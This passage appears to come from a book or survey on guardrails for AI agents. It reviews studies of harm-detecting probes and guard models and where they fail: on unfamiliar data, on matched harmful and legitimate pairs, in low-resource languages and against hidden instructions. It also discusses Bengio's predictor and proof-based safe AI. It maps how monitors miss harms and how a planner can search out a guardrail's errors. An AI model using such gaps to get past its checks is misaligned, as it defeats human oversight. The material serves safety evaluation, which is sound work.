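The robots in these experiments had to avoid spills, collisions and toppled blocks. A general agent might pay invoices, write software or answer a patient's questions, and its guardrail would have to detect harm in all of these tasks. The differences between the two settings make a learned constraint harder to trust in some ways and easier in others. The most direct evidence on how far the robot results carry over comes from classifiers that detect harmful requests to language models and harmful actions by them.

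### Harms without a sensor or a brake

A camera shows spilled sweets, and two people who look at the picture will almost always give it the same label. Harm done with words or software often depends on facts that the text doesn't contain. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the label as

H = h(T, I, C),

where T is the text of a request, I is the intention behind it and C is the context, including whether the person has authorisation. A question about a malicious program may come from a team cleaning up after an attack or from someone who wants to spread the program. If both use the same words, any function of T alone must give both the same answer, as with the still photograph of the car.

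The labels are also less certain. Schwarz had a language model label his 900 test requests independently, and it agreed with him on 94.2%. The disputed cases hardly changed his results, but they would matter for a guardrail that is allowed to miss only 2% of hazards.

A general agent also meets far more kinds of situations than a robot with one tower of blocks. Even the toy car, with three state variables, needed hundreds of random drives, and an office has too many variables to list, let alone sample.

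Harm may also take a long time to appear. Suppose an agent copies a customer list to a shared folder, then makes that folder, which looks empty, public a week later. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they publish the list. *PASTABench* (2026) points out that existing guards typically check each decision separately, which makes cumulative risks hard to detect, while methods that analyse the complete record detect them too late. A learned critic can also give delayed harm too little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm 1,000 steps ahead counts for only 0.004% of its size.

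A car can brake to a standstill as its backup policy, but stopping may not be safe for a general agent. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, doctors will find some patients' records in the old system and others in the new one. Engineers can build an undo function for a database, but they can't undo a message that someone has already read.

An agent that can write and revise its own plans may search far more widely than a robot planner with 300 action sequences, and so find more of the guardrail's errors.

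### Broad training and time to ask

The robots' world models learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many descriptions of fraud, injury and deception. A guardrail may therefore only have to find the concept of harm in the model's activations, rather than learn it from scratch. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and they serve as a latent state.

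Researchers look for such concepts with probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations without changing the model. A probe for harm is a cost predicate on a latent state, much like the failure classifiers in the robot experiments. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of harmful and harmless text. The paper covers only one model.

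General agents also often have more time for safety checks than robots do. A robot arm may need a decision 15 times a second, but an agent about to pay an invoice can usually wait for a person or a slower, better classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage check at Google DeepMind on requests related to cyberattacks. A probe that takes little compute decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to a large language model. The combination had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was wide.

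An agent can also decline a task before it starts. This is usually safe, but if the request was legitimate, useful work goes undone. If the agent has already moved half of a hospital's records, stopping is not enough, because the transfer still has to be finished or reversed.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Classifiers that score well on familiar data can generalise very poorly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish one collection of harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections. On two harmful collections absent from training, they detected 0% to 43% of the requests, depending on the model and the training data. They still classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless instructions correctly, so most of the new errors were false-safe. Using larger language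 models did not consistently improve the results.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. The probes still classified most of them as harmful. On familiar data, a simple classifier that counted only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes. Both results suggest that the probes relied heavily on wording.

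Those probes had narrow training data, but more variety doesn't remove the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections with 105,000 examples of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. He trained probes on all but one collection and tested them on the one left out. He measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a harmful example scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on familiar collections and 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. Across four models, testing on familiar collections overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

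An average AUC of 0.912 is still far better than guessing, but detection varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of one unfamiliar collection of attacks on tool-using agents and only 42.8% of an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests. A probe on a smaller model detected none of the agent attacks.

One possible reason is that the activations also contain information about where an example came from. A separate classifier identified the source collection with 89% accuracy, so a probe can score well by learning the format of each collection. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. But removing the features he identified as shortcuts hardly changed the results, so he doesn't claim that they caused the gap.

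Probes can generalise better with little extra computation. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each input asking the language model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. They tested three models on unfamiliar datasets, and AUC rose by up to about 4 points on average across the nine datasets with harmful examples. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved AUC as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

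In another test of transfer between sources, two of the models already had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. The third model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with the instruction. David and Fomin explain that this model had represented harm in different directions for different sources, and that the instruction aligned those directions. If so, the model already represented harm in each source, but a probe trained on one source couldn't reliably detect it in another. David and Fomin, who both work at the security vendor Zenity, don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

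### Pairs that differ in the harm

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that any threshold will work in practice. Schwarz trained simple probes on broad collections and set their thresholds to detect about 95% of harmful requests. He then tested them on 70 pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, where one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. On these pairs, the AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860 for the five models.

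The results also depended on the type of probe and its training data:

| Probe | Harmful requests detected | Legitimate partners blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, 200 training requests | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three other classifiers, same training requests | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two methods with 3,008 training requests in 43 categories | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The simple probe mostly detected the topic. It blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in a standard test set, so that test would not have revealed the problem. The other classifiers trained on the same requests blocked fewer of the legitimate requests in the pairs but let through many more harmful ones. Training on broader data gave a much better balance on these pairs. But on three further sets of pairs, the detection rates of the probes trained on broader data ranged from 56% to 91%.

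Schwarz also trained classifiers directly on matched pairs. These reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets. Unlike the planner's latent state in the maze, the activations contained much of the relevant information, but probes trained on the original data hadn't learned to use it. Some of the improvement may come from wording habits of the language models that generated the pairs. A classifier trained only on word frequencies in the same pairs reached an AUC of 0.955.

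*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports the same gap between information and its use in recordings of agents that call software tools. In one set of paired safe and unsafe recordings, the messages and final action were identical, but the unsafe version lacked some information in the description of the tool that the agent called. Three guard models, language models trained to label content safe or unsafe, ranked these pairs no better than chance. Yet a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and a direction in the activations of general-purpose models ranked up to 98% correctly. When Jiao and Anderson made the same change to a tool the agent never called, ranking accuracy fell to near chance, as it should.

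They also found that unsafe tool use and openly harmful content lie in almost perpendicular directions in the activations. A probe that has learned only one may therefore miss the other, so a guardrail probably needs training examples of both, even if one kind is harder to collect.

Their own classifier learned from six sets of agent recordings. The table compares its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases, when each set was part of the training data and when they withheld it completely:

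| Test set | Included in training | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 |

It generalised well to two of the six unfamiliar sets. On TraceSafe, it scored about what random guessing would on an evenly divided set, even though the activations had ranked the TraceSafe pairs well. Its average on unfamiliar sets was still higher than that of the strongest guard model, which scored 61.1.

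### Other languages and longer inputs

The results of tests across languages depend just as much on the choice of harmless examples. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe on English requests and tested it on translations into nine languages. Its AUC was at least 0.977 in every language when the harmless requests were clearly harmless. The AUC was 0.993 in French, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones.

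Poor machine translation may explain part of the result for Amharic, but not the whole pattern. Telugu and Vietnamese had almost the same translation score, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. A second model showed a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports that harmful prompts in such languages are only weakly connected to a model's English representation of safety, though its evidence is correlational.

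Training a guard model on related languages may help it handle a new one. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for Indic languages that reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 in Konkani and 0.84 in Nepali when classifying users' messages, without training on either language.

Longer inputs caused a different failure, which Kramár and colleagues largely fixed. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 14% of short harmful prompts but 99% of long ones. They replaced the average with the highest score in any short stretch of text. The best-tested version missed 9% of short prompts and 3% of long ones, even though it was trained only on short ones. Training another design on long prompts reduced its misses on them to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. The fix was possible because the engineers knew in advance how the new inputs would differ. Their work informed the probes that Google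 now uses in Gemini.

All these classifiers classify text or actions that already exist. A guardrail cost inside a planner would have to evaluate latent states predicted by a world model, and those predictions can omit important information, such as the obstacles lost in Kwon and colleagues' driving study. A probe's good results on real inputs are therefore closer to a best case for how well a guardrail cost would work.

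### Bengio's predictor as a guardrail

LeCun's design puts the guardrail inside the agent's objective, but other proposals keep the judgement of harm separate from the agent. In *Introducing LawZero*, Yoshua Bengio describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without goals or memory of its own. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the system would reject the action if that probability was too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea.

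The predictor would weigh several explanations of the evidence instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose one explanation has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance. If the guardrail used only the most likely explanation, it would allow the action under a 1% limit on the chance of harm. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%, so the guardrail rejects the action. This is a principled way to handle epistemic uncertainty, but it can't help if every explanation the predictor considers leaves out the hazard. The ensembles failed in the same way when they agreed on the wrong speed in the slippery zone.

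Keeping the predictor outside the planner also gives the agent fewer chances to find the predictor's errors, as long as the agent doesn't keep resubmitting plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the design in more detail, suggests that the predictor could also evaluate an agent's policy during training and propose safer changes. Training could then favour whatever the predictor wrongly approves, which would bring the problem back. The paper leaves open whether such a guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

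### Guaranteed safe AI

A second proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), replaces the estimate with a proof. It requires three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its environment, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

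Exact checks on barrier functions use this arrangement. They avoid errors between test points, and a planner can't find an exception to a valid proof by comparing more plans. But the proof applies only to the modelled world. A planner that gains from driving fast will drive right up to the proven limit, which leaves no margin if the road is wetter than the model assumes.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says such world models "remain challenging to construct". It also discusses turning parts of what an AI has learned into verified code. To illustrate the limits, it gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but can't program the way she recognises her mother. A rule about stopping distance can be programmed like the steering, but a rule against deception is harder to program because recognising deception is closer to recognising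 a face.

Each proposal therefore removes some causes of false-safe errors and leaves others:

| Cause of error | Bengio's predictor | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or definition of harm | Remains | Remains, in the specification |
| Hazard missing from the model | Remains | Remains |
| Confident error in an unfamiliar situation | Smaller if one of the explanations is right | Avoided if the model is cautious enough |
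| Error between tested cases | Remains | Avoided by the proof |
| Search for wrongly approved plans | Smaller if the agent can't retry or train against it | Avoided inside the model, but not where the model is wrong |

### What a credible claim would have to show

A developer who claims that a guardrail cost makes an agent safe should first test it on matched pairs of cases that differ only in the hazard. The developer should report how many harmful cases the guardrail accepts and how many safe ones it refuses at the threshold the agent will use, because Schwarz's probes ranked 83% to 93% of pairs correctly and still blocked most legitimate requests. Jiao and Anderson's control is also worth copying. If an irrelevant change affects the score as much as the hazard does, the guardrail is responding to something other than the hazard. A word-counting classifier can show whether the wording alone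 is enough to tell the harmful cases from the safe ones.

The developer should also report errors for each type of hazard. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models' F1 scores varied between risk categories, with a standard deviation generally above 10 points. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard detected 97% of openly harmful requests but only 27% of malicious instructions hidden in outside material. Measuring each type separately requires many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1%, a test needs about 300 hazards with no misses, so ten types need about 3,000. The test should include some types that were left out of training, because the agent will meet hazards that nobody has labelled.

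These cases must include plans that the agent's own planner has chosen, using as much search as in normal use. Schwarz and Fomin both tested fixed collections, and Fomin warns that his method doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. *EMBGuard* (2026) partly meets this requirement for agents that act in physical settings. It tests a guardrail on the risky step of a recorded task, gives the guardrail's feedback to the agent and examines the agent's next proposed action. This can show whether wrong feedback leads to a bad correction, but not how often a planner that compares thousands of plans will find one the guardrail wrongly accepts.

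The last requirement is a signal from outside the latent state, like the infrared camera that Kim and colleagues used for the wax. For an agent, the signal could be a bank's payment record, an access log or a permission that a person enters in a separate system. Jiao and Anderson describe an agent that should only check an invoice but pays it. The supplier and amount are correct, so nothing in the payment looks wrong, but a payment system that requires separate authorisation would still stop it. The agent must not be able to alter the signal, and the signal must arrive before the harm is irreversible. Signals for payments and file access can meet both conditions, but there is no record of what a listener has come to believe, so a guardrail against deception would be much harder to check this way.
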